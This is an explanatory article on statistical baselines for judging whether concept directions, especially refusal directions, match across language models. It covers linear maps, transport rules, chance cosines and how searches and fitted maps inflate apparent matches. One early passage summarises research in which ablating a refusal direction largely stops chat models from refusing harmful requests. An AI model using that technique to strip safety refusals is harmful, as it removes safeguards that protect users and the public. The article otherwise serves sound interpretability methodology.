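# Chance matches between concept directions in different language models: null baselines, controls and tests

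## Comparing a direction in one model with a direction in another

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Researchers most often read the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Every layer then adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks to the residual stream. The length of the residual stream vector is the model's width, which is the same at every layer but varies between models. A width of 2,048 is common for small models and 4,096 for somewhat larger ones.

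Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector in activation space that stands for the concept. The standard way to find one needs a contrast set: prompts with labels for having or lacking the concept. Run the model on all of them, average the activations within each class, and subtract:

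$$r = \mu_{1} - \mu_{0}$$

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used the difference of means between activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The researchers computed one vector for each layer and each token position in the part of the chat template that follows the instruction, then kept the vector that did best on another 32 prompts of each kind. Adding this vector to the residual stream made chat models refuse harmless requests (one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga), and projecting it out largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

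A direction found this way is specific to a model, a layer, a token position and a set of prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the same difference between class averages on several sets of prompts, and so gets several refusal directions.

Researchers want to know whether the refusal directions of two models are in some sense the same. If they are, a tool built for one model might work on the other without new labels, and the match would be some evidence that separately trained models learn common concepts. For example, model A might have width 2,048 and refusal direction $r_A$, while model B has width 4,096 and refusal direction $r_B$.

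The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, so it is undefined when one vector has 2,048 entries and the other has 4,096. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would give a meaningless number, since entry 17 of A's residual stream does not correspond to entry 17 of B's. This problem would remain even if the widths were equal, because one could rotate a model's whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same model in different coordinates (some details of normalisation aside).

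What the two models do have in common is the text that one can feed them.

### Fitting a map between the models

The procedure starts by running both models on the same $n$ prompts and recording one activation per prompt from each. A's activations form the rows of a matrix $X$ with 2,048 columns, and B's form the rows of a matrix $Y$ with 4,096. Row $i$ of both matrices comes from prompt $i$. This pairing is the only connection between the two models, and every later step depends on it.

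Researchers can choose which token and layer to read activations from. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, use the last token of the prompt and rescale every activation to length one. For refusal, they usually read halfway through each model's layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read activations at about 44% of the model's depth. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fix a layer in the smaller model and search the larger one for the layer whose activations correlate best with it.

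Researchers also have to choose the prompts used to fit the map. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. Armstrong and colleagues start from 5,400 ordinary questions and in some runs add harmful and harmless instructions, without labels saying which are which. In their refusal experiment, 128 prompts per class define the direction, another 256 are available for fitting the map and 64 more test the result, with no overlap between the three sets.

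The next step is to fit a linear map that predicts B's activation $h_B$ from A's activation $h_A$. Most of this work uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{M,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| h_B^{(i)} - M h_A^{(i)} - b \|^2 + \lambda \|M\|_F^2$$

Here $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, and the offset $b$ accounts for the difference between the two models' average activations. If $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the data with the averages subtracted, the solution is $M = Y_c^\top X_c (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1}$. In the example, $M$ has 4,096 × 2,048 entries, about 8.4 million. Each of B's coordinates has its own 2,048 coefficients, so with fewer than 2,048 prompts an unpenalised fit has infinitely many solutions, and the penalty selects one. Researchers choose $\lambda$ based on the error on prompts not used in the fit. Armstrong and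 colleagues leave out one prompt at a time and try eleven values of $\lambda$, while Sadeghi and Becker use a separate batch of 3,200 texts.

The main alternative is a rotation map, also called an orthogonal Procrustes map, which may turn A's space but not stretch it. Factor the matrix $Y_c^\top X_c$ by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a turn, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another turn: $Y_c^\top X_c = U S V^\top$. Then throw away the stretch:

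$$Q = U V^\top$$

When $Q$ maps 2,048 dimensions to 4,096, its columns are perpendicular and have length one, so it places A's space inside B's without changing lengths or angles. A rotation map has fewer free parameters than a ridge map (about 6.3 million against 8.4 million in the example), but both are flexible enough to produce agreement by themselves.

Either kind of linear map takes A's 2,048 dimensions to a subspace of at most 2,048 dimensions in B's 4,096-dimensional space, so it cannot reproduce any part of $r_B$ outside that subspace, however good the fit. Chen and colleagues suggest that this limit partly explains why, in their experiments, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many candidate features) transferred from a smaller model did worse than ones trained on the larger model.

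### Carrying the direction: two transport rules

One can then use the map to transfer A's direction into B. The method depends on what the direction is for, and Chen and colleagues gave separate rules for two uses.

Suppose first that the direction is for steering, that is, for adding to activations in order to change behaviour. If A's activation moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, put both points through the map and subtract. The offset cancels, and B's activation has moved by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A steering direction therefore goes forward through the map, without the offset:

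$$r_{A\to B} = M_{A\to B}\, r_A$$

If the direction is a difference of means, one can instead map the activations of every prompt in the contrast set and then subtract one class average from the other. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this gives the same vector as mapping the direction itself, apart from the effect of any rescaling along the way.

A probe is for reading. It is a vector $w$ that turns an activation into a score, $w^\top h$, and a high score means that the concept is probably present. To use A's probe on B, translate B's activation back into A's space, with a reverse map $M_{B\to A}$, and score it there:

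$$w_A^\top (M_{B\to A} h_B + b') = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

The vector that does this job directly in B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$: a probe travels by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score alike and leaves the ranking of prompts as it was. Note that the reverse map is a separate fit, with the two models exchanged. It cannot be the inverse of the forward map, because a matrix between spaces of unequal width has none. (Chen and colleagues train the two maps together, with a penalty that pushes each to undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit them separately.)

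Both rules take in 2,048 numbers and return 4,096, so using the wrong one still gives a vector of the right length, but its direction can be very different. For example, suppose both models have width two, and B stores the first coordinate at ten times A's scale and the second at the same scale. A displacement of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because larger numbers need a smaller weight to give the same score. The two results have a cosine of about 0.2. This difference comes entirely from the stretching. If the map is a rotation $Q$, its inverse is $Q^\top$, and both rules give $Qr$.

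How much performance a probe loses under the wrong rule depends on the target model. Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment probes between three models, one each from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. When Gemma was the target, probes carried by the probe rule kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, while those carried by the steering rule kept between −10 and 17%. When LLaMA or Qwen was the target, probes carried by the steering rule still kept 62 to 87%, so someone who tested only those pairs might well have missed the error.

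### Scoring the carried direction

B also has a native direction, $r_B$, computed from B's own activations and labels. The simplest way to compare the carried direction with $r_B$ is to take their cosine similarity, which is now defined because both vectors have 4,096 entries.

One can also use both directions as probes on labelled prompts and compare their accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker measure accuracy as the probability that a random prompt with the concept scores higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives one half, so they subtract one half from each probe's accuracy, then divide the carried probe's result by the native probe's.

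For a direction that is supposed to govern refusal, the most natural test is to steer with it. Add the carried direction to B's residual stream, count how many harmless requests B now refuses, and do the same with the native direction. Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate under each direction and $E_0$ the rate with no intervention. Recovery is 0 if the carried direction does nothing and 1 if it does as much as the native one, and it can go above 1.

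The comparison is fair only if both directions are applied equally strongly. For each target model, Armstrong and colleagues use the lowest of five strengths at which the native direction makes the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at the strengths where they disturb next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Recovery divides by the native effect, so that effect must also be large enough. Armstrong and colleagues dropped one model, Mistral-7B, as a refusal target because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with.

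These scores can disagree widely. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions into Gemma from the other two models, the directions had cosines of only −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, but 72% and 70% of its steering effect. They think this is probably because most of the length of Gemma's own vector, which is also a poor probe, lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a functional match, and a claim that two directions "match" is incomplete unless it names the score.

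### Three null hypotheses

Suppose that A's refusal direction, carried into B, scores well by one of these measures. Whether the score is impressive depends on the null distribution, the scores that the same procedure gives once one has removed the relation in question. But there are several relations one might remove, and they correspond to quite different null hypotheses:

- The two models are unrelated. A's activation on a prompt carries no information about B's activation on that prompt. Researchers imitate this with a shuffled pairing, fitting the map on activations of different prompts in the two models.
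- The models are related, but refusal is no better matched than an arbitrary labelling. Here one keeps the pairing and shuffles the labels, so that a coin toss decides which prompts count as "harmful".
- The carried direction matches some neighbouring concept equally well. No shuffling imitates this. It takes native directions for the neighbours, or a task on which the neighbours behave differently.

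Two capable language models are very unlikely to be unrelated in this sense. Both were trained on human text, and activations in both will vary with a prompt's language, length and topic, and with whether it contains code. A map that captured only those properties would comfortably beat a shuffled pairing, even though it carried no information about refusal. Beating the shuffled pairing therefore barely changes how likely the other two hypotheses are.

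For the arbitrary labelling, consider the extreme case in which the map is exact and $h_B = M h_A + b$ on every prompt. Then, however one divides the prompts into two groups, A's difference of means lands precisely on B's. The cosine is 1 for harmful against harmless prompts. It is also 1 for prompts with an even number of letters against prompts with an odd number. The models could not be more closely related, and the perfect score for refusal is still no evidence about refusal in particular. (It doesn't count against a shared refusal direction either: if everything corresponds, refusal does too.)

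Shuffling only A's labels tests something different from shuffling both models' labels. Sadeghi and Becker shuffle only A's and take the cosine with B's true direction. This checks whether an arbitrary vector carried from A to B would have landed near B's direction anyway, which could happen if a few axes of very high variance dominate the map's output. Using the same shuffled labels in both models checks whether the concept is matched better than an arbitrary division of the prompts. In the exact case, refusal could easily pass the first check but would not stand out at all in the second.

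A direction meant to capture refusal may instead capture the neighbouring concept of harmfulness, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, that activations at the template tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses, and that the two are not always strongly correlated. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also produce refusals. If a direction carried over from A makes B refuse, it may therefore match either B's harmfulness direction or its refusal direction, and the refusals alone can't show which. A test like the paper's reply inversion task, in which the two directions push behaviour opposite ways, could distinguish them.

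Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so a direction computed from these prompts may also partly separate the datasets by style. A shuffled-label baseline can't rule this out, because any real difference between the two classes can outperform random labels.

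## How similar unrelated directions look by chance

Suppose that A's refusal direction, carried into B, has a cosine of 0.1 with B's native direction, which is an angle of 84°. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a match that looks this weak can be very strong evidence against chance or no evidence at all, depending mostly on how evenly B's activations spread over those dimensions and how many candidates the researcher looked at before picking this one.

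### Two independent directions

Start with the simplest null distribution. Pick two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in $d$ dimensions independently, with every direction equally likely. Turn the coordinates so that $v$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just $u_1$, the first entry of $u$. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of $u$'s entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square has an expected value of $1/d$:

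$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\cos(u,v)] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 at $d$ = 4,096. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of a chance cosine $\rho$, which is proportional to $(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. For large $d$ this is practically a normal curve. At $d$ = 4,096, 95% of chance cosines lie between −0.031 and 0.031, and a cosine above 0.1 occurs about once in 10 billion pairs.

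That would settle the matter if every direction really were equally likely, which is far from true of language models.

### Uneven variance and effective dimension

Activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of B's activations, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the variances along its perpendicular principal axes. Now draw $u$ and $v$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$. Along these axes, $u^\top v$ is the sum of the products $u_i v_i$. Each product has mean 0 and variance $\lambda_i^2$, so the variance of the sum is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. Each vector's squared length is about $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. Dividing one by the other gives

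$$\mathrm{Var}[\cos(u,v)] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

This $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes, it equals $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all of it lies along one axis. In the chance cosine it takes the place of $d$. If 50 axes share the variance equally and the rest have none, the standard deviation is 0.14, whatever the model's width. (The formula is exact in such cases, and only approximate when a few axes dominate but the others still matter.)

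The covariance of activations, $\Sigma$, is the right matrix for directions computed from random labels. If a coin toss decides each prompt's class, the difference of means is an average of random deviations, so its covariance is $\Sigma$ times a constant, which cancels in the cosine. Using $\Sigma$ for directions of real, unrelated concepts, however, is an assumption.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to its residual stream, which has width 4,096. For a null distribution, they compared each layer's vector on one token with the next layer's vector on a different token. The cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the equal-variance figure. That standard deviation corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 940. Under this null distribution,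 a cosine of 0.1 is about three standard deviations from zero and would occur around once in a thousand pairs, instead of once in 10 billion under equal variance.

The residual stream itself may be much more uneven. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models with 12 layers, width 768 and 125 million parameters, and computed the participation ratio of the residual stream at each layer. It fell to around 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. At an effective dimension of 10, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is about 0.3, so a cosine of 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance. Researchers often read refusal directions from the middle layers. These numbers may not carry over to large models, but there is some evidence that larger models also concentrate their activations in few dimensions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026)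 reports that a standard model with 2 billion parameters effectively uses less than 5% of the dimensions of its feed-forward activations by about layer 10. That measure adds up energy along the raw coordinates without subtracting the mean, so it is not quite the same as the participation ratio.

Effective dimension is also an average over pairs of directions, so chance cosines with a particular native direction $r_B$ can vary more than it suggests. For a fixed $r_B$, the variance of the chance cosine is roughly the share of B's total variance that lies along $r_B$. If that share is 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.32, even though the effective dimension could be close to 100, which would suggest 0.10.

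The mean of chance cosines can also differ from 0, because activations often share a large offset. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found a non-zero average cosine between pairs of residual stream activations in every GPT-2 model it tested. The average was substantial in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and much smaller in Llama-2. A few coordinates can account for most of it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that three coordinates supplied more than 80% of the average cosine between random tokens in several layers of older models of width 768. A difference of means avoids this problem because the offset cancels in the subtraction. The average activation on harmful prompts alone still contains the offset, so two such averages from one model could have a high cosine for that reason alone.

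Uneven variance matters for behavioural scores too. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations of GPT-2 small along random directions and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Directions whose covariance matched that of real activations changed the predictions more than directions drawn with equal variance on every axis. If a steering direction has a larger effect than the equal-variance directions but not the covariance-matched ones, it may just lie where activations vary a lot.

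### What searching adds

Researchers seldom compare a single pair. Suppose that someone compares B's native direction with $M$ unrelated candidates and reports the best match. With equal variances, the chance that a given candidate has a cosine above $t$ is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most $M e^{-dt^2/2}$. This stops being informative once it reaches 1, which happens at

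$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}$$

The average of the best cosine can't be higher than this value, whether or not the candidates are independent of each other. The bound is 0.082 for a million candidates at $d$ = 4,096 and 0.53 for a thousand candidates in 50 dimensions.

The exact density from Cai and colleagues gives somewhat lower typical values. The table is for the case where variance is equal across the stated number of dimensions, candidates are independent, and only positive cosines count as matches. Accepting either sign would in effect double the number of candidates. The middle row uses the effective dimension implied by the Llama measurement.

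| Dimensions | Standard deviation of one cosine | Median best of 1,000 | Median best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 940 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

In one search in twenty, the best cosine would exceed 0.083 for a million candidates in 4,096 dimensions and 0.52 for a thousand candidates in 50 dimensions. The best cosine rises slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on that number only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by about half, while going from 4,096 dimensions to 50 raises it roughly eightfold.

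A plausible search can make $M$ large. If a researcher computes a refusal direction at every layer and at five token positions in two 32-layer models, each model has 160 directions, which gives 25,600 pairs. Repeating this for 20 concepts gives 512,000 pairs. If B has a dictionary of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features at each of its 32 layers (an assumption, though not an extreme one), a single direction from A has about 2.1 million candidates in B. Comparing every feature in one such dictionary from A with every feature in one from B gives 4.3 billion pairs. For that last search, the bound is only 0.10 at $d$ = 4,096, but it is 0.22 at an effective dimension of 940.

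Many of these candidates are nearly copies of each other. The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so 32 layers offer fewer than 32 independent chances of a match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that correlation between layers lowers the effective number of comparisons in a search over pairs of layers, but that a larger search still tends to inflate the best score. They tested this inflation on artificial models whose layers contained independent random numbers, using a score that compares two whole sets of activations rather than two directions. The highest score over all pairs of layers was clearly larger with 128 layers than with 2.

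The inflation also substantially affected results for real models. Earlier work had compared language and vision models using their most similar pair of layers, and found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models. For one common similarity score, the correlation between similarity and language-model capability was 0.86. It fell to 0.45 after Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and for the search over layers.

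A search can also combine several candidates. In a genetics example, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. A standard selection method picks 25 of these measurements, and the fitted values have a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. A correlation is the cosine of two vectors after their means are subtracted, so here each person corresponds to a dimension. If all the measurements were independent of the gene, the best single one would typically have a correlation of about 0.44 with it in absolute value. A freely weighted combination of 25 chosen measurements can have a much higher correlation.

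Fan and colleagues define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation that any weighted combination of $s$ out of $p$ unrelated variables reaches in a sample of $n$. They show that when the variables are uncorrelated and $n$ is large enough relative to $s$ and $\log p$, $n$ times the square of this maximum behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest out of $p$ squared standard normal variables. The 0.92 should be compared with this kind of maximum for $s$ = 25, not with zero. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) extends the idea beyond linear regression. For directions, a match to $r_B$ built from several of A's features needs a much higher threshold than a match that uses one selected feature. Fitting a map between the models adds another kind of freedom, and can create chance matches without any search over candidates.

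### Contrast sets with few prompts

So far the directions have been assumed to be random. A direction computed from too few prompts can also be close to random, yet still appear to work very well on those prompts.

Split $n$ prompts into two equal classes by coin toss, and suppose that activations have variance $\sigma^2$ along each of $d$ axes. The average of $n/2$ prompts has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ along each axis, so the difference between two such averages has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Over $d$ axes this adds up to a vector of length about $2\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. Now project the same prompts onto this vector. The gap between the two class averages is exactly the vector's length, while individual prompts scatter around their class average with a standard deviation of about $\sigma$. The classes are therefore apart by

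$$2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \ \text{standard deviations}$$

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal directions from 256 instructions. For $n$ = 256 and $d$ = 2,048, the gap is 5.7 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the classes would misclassify only about 0.2% of the prompts, even though the labels are meaningless. On new prompts, the gap would be zero on average.

If the variance is uneven, the same calculation gives a separation of $2\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/n}$ standard deviations. At an effective dimension of 50, randomly splitting 256 prompts into two equal groups gives a separation of only 0.9 standard deviations. A low effective dimension therefore makes it harder for a difference of means to separate random labels, but it also makes chance cosines larger, so a moderate cosine is weak evidence. When the effective dimension is high, good separation on the original prompts is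 weak evidence because random labels also separate well.

A trained probe is more flexible, because it can choose any dividing hyperplane. A result usually called Cover's theorem (the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had an equivalent count, as *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) notes) gives the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can separate $n$ randomly labelled points perfectly. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses, the number of separable labellings is $2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$. There are $2^n$ labellings in all, so

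$$P(n,d) = 2^{1-n} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This probability is 1 when $n \le d$ and exactly one half at $n = 2d$. In a model of width 2,048, for any labelling of up to 2,048 prompts, some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly. The same is true for half of all labellings of 4,096 prompts. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that in high dimensions the probability drops from near 1 to near 0 almost as a step at $n = 2d$, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that it shrinks exponentially beyond that point. Allowing the hyperplane an offset has the same effect as adding one dimension.

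The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no unusually large group of them lies in a common lower-dimensional plane. Otherwise, fewer labellings are separable, according to *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026). The theorem does not depend on scale, and so does not depend on effective dimension. An unrestricted probe can separate two prompts along an axis with almost no variance by giving that axis a very large weight. A penalty on large weights makes this harder.

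Some real probes come close to this extreme. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form from activations in many language models. At the first layer of Llama-3-8B, the probe was 86% accurate, but a similar probe trained on arbitrary control labels was about as accurate. The probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy minus that of the control probe, was −0.003.

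Noise affects a comparison between two models' directions differently when both directions come from the same prompts. If each direction comes from its own set of prompts, the noise in the two is independent, and the chance cosine has the standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ derived above. If both come from the same prompts with the same labels, the noise is shared, and even random labels can give a high cosine, as in the earlier case of an exact map. In that case, $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ would greatly understate how large chance cosines can be.

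### Contrast sets with many prompts, and many contrasts

Collecting more prompts shrinks the noise, which seems like the obvious remedy. Unfortunately it does nothing about systematic differences between the classes other than the concept. Suppose that the harmful prompts are slightly longer than the harmless ones, and that this shifts the class average by $\delta$ along some "length" axis. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the model doesn't represent the concept at all. The difference of means is then the shift plus noise, and its cosine with the length axis is about

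$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\sigma^2 d/n}}$$

When $d$ = 2,048, the variances are equal, and the shift is half a standard deviation, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.09 with 256 prompts, so the estimate is almost entirely noise. The cosine rises to 0.66 with 25,600 prompts and 0.99 with 2.56 million.

The same procedure can be run in two models of that width, using separate prompts from the same two sources and a map that carries one model's length axis exactly onto the other's. The cosine between the carried and native directions is then roughly the square of the numbers above, giving 0.008, 0.44 and 0.99. The chance standard deviation at this width is 0.022, so the match is indistinguishable from chance with 256 prompts and about 20 standard deviations above it with 25,600. The second result is highly significant and would replicate on new prompts from the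 same sources, but it is entirely due to prompt length.

The same goes for format, topic, or any other property that differs between the classes and that both models represent. The size of the shift here is made up, but some such difference is hard to avoid when the two classes come from different datasets, as they did for Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions. A larger contrast set makes the problem worse, because even a very small difference eventually outweighs the noise. A second contrast set with different sources, or with length and format balanced between the classes, is more informative than a larger version of the first.

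Testing many concepts makes it likely that some will match by chance. Suppose 100 concepts have no counterpart in the other model, and a match is any cosine in the top 5% of the null distribution. About five concepts will pass, and the probability that at least one does is 99.4% if the tests are independent. At an effective dimension of 50, the highest of the 100 cosines would typically be 0.34. A paper that reported only that concept would look convincing, and readers could not correct for the search without knowing that 99 others were tested.

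## Why a fitted linear map can make almost any direction match

The chance cosines above assume that no map has been fitted between the two models. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.6 without a map, but a fitted map can routinely produce that value even when the models have nothing in common and the labels were chosen by coin toss. The reasons are mostly simple algebra, so where no study is named, the results here are derived from stated assumptions, not measured.

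### The labels hardly matter

A contrast set has $n_1$ prompts with the concept and $n_0$ without it. The difference of means is a weighted sum of their activations, $r = \sum_i a_i h^{(i)}$, where the weight $a_i$ is $1/n_1$ for prompts with the concept and $-1/n_0$ for prompts without it. The weights add up to zero.

Now let $e^{(i)} = h_B^{(i)} - M h_A^{(i)} - b$ be the error that the map makes on prompt $i$. Multiply both sides by $a_i$ and add up over the prompts. The offset cancels, which leaves

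$$r_B - M r_A = \sum_i a_i e^{(i)} = \bar e_1 - \bar e_0$$

where $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_0$ are the map's average errors in the two classes. In words, the native direction minus the carried direction is the difference of means of the map's errors. This holds for any linear map and any labels. With an exact map, as in the earlier example, the errors are zero. But small errors are enough to put the carried direction close to the native one, whatever the labels.

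The identity also gives a lower limit on the cosine. The carried and native directions differ by a vector of length $\|\bar e_1 - \bar e_0\|$, so as long as that is shorter than $r_B$ itself,

$$\cos(M r_A,\, r_B) \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{\|\bar e_1 - \bar e_0\|^2}{\|r_B\|^2}}$$

The quantity under the root is a kind of R² for a single contrast. The cosine will be high if the map's average errors are similar in the two classes, which can happen in several ways without a shared concept.

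### Unrelated models can match on the fitting prompts

Suppose B's activations are random numbers unrelated to the text. We fit an unpenalised linear map from A, which has width 2,048, to B on $n$ prompts, and compute both directions from those same prompts.

If $n$ is at most 2,048, the map has at least as many coefficients for each coordinate of B as there are values to reproduce. The fit is then exact unless A's activations are linearly dependent. With an exact fit, the carried direction equals the native one, so the cosine is 1 for every labelling of the prompts.

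Researchers do fit maps with this few examples. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fits a full square matrix and an offset by ordinary least squares on only 140 pairs of vectors, to predict how a steering vector changes a later layer of the same model. Such a fit would match its own 140 pairs perfectly even if the vectors in each pair were unrelated, so the map should be judged on concepts left out of the fit, where the cosine was 0.85. A baseline that ignored the steering vector and always predicted the same shift got 0.31, so 0.85 should be compared with that rather than with zero.

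With more prompts than dimensions, the fit is no longer exact. The values of each coordinate of B across the $n$ prompts form a vector in $n$-dimensional space, and least squares projects it onto the subspace spanned by A's $d$ coordinates. On average, about $d/n$ of a random vector's squared length lies in any given $d$-dimensional subspace, so the in-sample R² for random values is about $d/n$.

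For the cosine, split the weights $a$ into a part $a_\parallel$ inside that subspace and a part $a_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The carried direction is the sum of B's activations weighted by $a_\parallel$, while the native direction uses all of $a$. Because B's activations are random, the two parts contribute nearly perpendicular vectors (assuming that B's effective dimension is large), with lengths proportional to $\|a_\parallel\|$ and $\|a_\perp\|$. Therefore

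$$\cos(M r_A,\, r_B) \approx \frac{\|a_\parallel\|}{\|a\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where the last step assumes coin-toss labels. For $d$ = 2,048 and $n$ = 5,400, the R² is 0.38 and the cosine 0.62. Note that $d$ here is A's full width. Unpenalised least squares can use an axis with almost no variance as easily as any other, so a low effective dimension in A doesn't help.

Real labels make this worse. The weights $a$ are the centred labels times a constant, so $\|a_\parallel\|^2/\|a\|^2$ is the R² from predicting the labels from A's activations. If A represents harmfulness clearly, this R² could easily be 0.9, which would give a cosine of 0.95 even though B's activations are still pure noise. Coin-toss labels would give a cosine of only 0.62. A researcher who compared the two cosines could conclude that the models specifically share harmfulness, when the comparison shows only that A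 represents it.

None of this holds on new prompts. The fitted map is noise, and the cosine between carried and native directions scatters around zero. If A's activations are normally distributed, the map's held-out R² would be about −0.6, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

In-sample scores are also inflated when the models are related. If the best possible linear map accounts for 48% of B's variance, an unpenalised fit on 5,400 prompts would have an in-sample R² of about 0.68, and directions for coin-toss labels would match with a cosine of 0.82. Gröger and colleagues prove a similar result for linear CKA, a common score that compares two whole sets of activations. With a fixed number of prompts and a fixed shared signal, the score tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal is.

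### Related models match on new prompts too

Arbitrary labels will still match on prompts left out of the fit if the map has a positive held-out R², because the map then predicts B's activations.

How well? Split the new prompts by coin toss. Both differences of means are then averages of random deviations, and if the effective dimension is not too small, their cosine will be close to

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat y^\top y]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\hat y\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|y\|^2}}$$

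where $y$ is B's activation with its mean removed and $\hat y$ is the map's prediction, treated the same way. Let $s$ be the typical length of $\hat y$ divided by that of $y$. If the map gets the average activation right, expanding the squared error gives

$$R^2 = 2\rho s - s^2 = \rho^2 - (\rho - s)^2 \le \rho^2$$

So when R² is positive, the typical cosine for a meaningless labelling is at least $\sqrt{R^2}$. It equals $\sqrt{R^2}$ when the map's predictions have the right scale and exceeds it otherwise, because rescaling the predictions changes R² but not the cosine.

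Armstrong and colleagues measured held-out R² for all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 models. Halfway through the layers, maps fitted on one domain of text had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from the same domain. At that R², labelling the prompts at random should give a cosine of about 0.69, so a reported cosine of 0.7 between refusal directions would be no better than chance.

The floor also depends on the layer. The average R² was 0.64 a quarter of the way through the layers, which put the floor at about 0.80, and 0.32 at the last layer, which put it at about 0.57. The cosine for nonsense labels should therefore be highest in the early layers, so a peak there for a real concept does not by itself show that the models share the concept most strongly in those layers.

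### Pairing prompts at random within each class

In the cases so far, either the two models' representations of individual prompts were related, or the match disappeared on new prompts. A fitted map can also make a concept direction match on new prompts when the two models' representations share only information about which class each prompt belongs to.

If we scramble the pairing between model A's and model B's activations within the harmful and harmless classes, A's activation on a request for bomb-making instructions might be paired with B's activation on a phishing email. Individual prompts no longer correspond, but each class still contains the same activations, so each model's class averages and difference of means stay the same.

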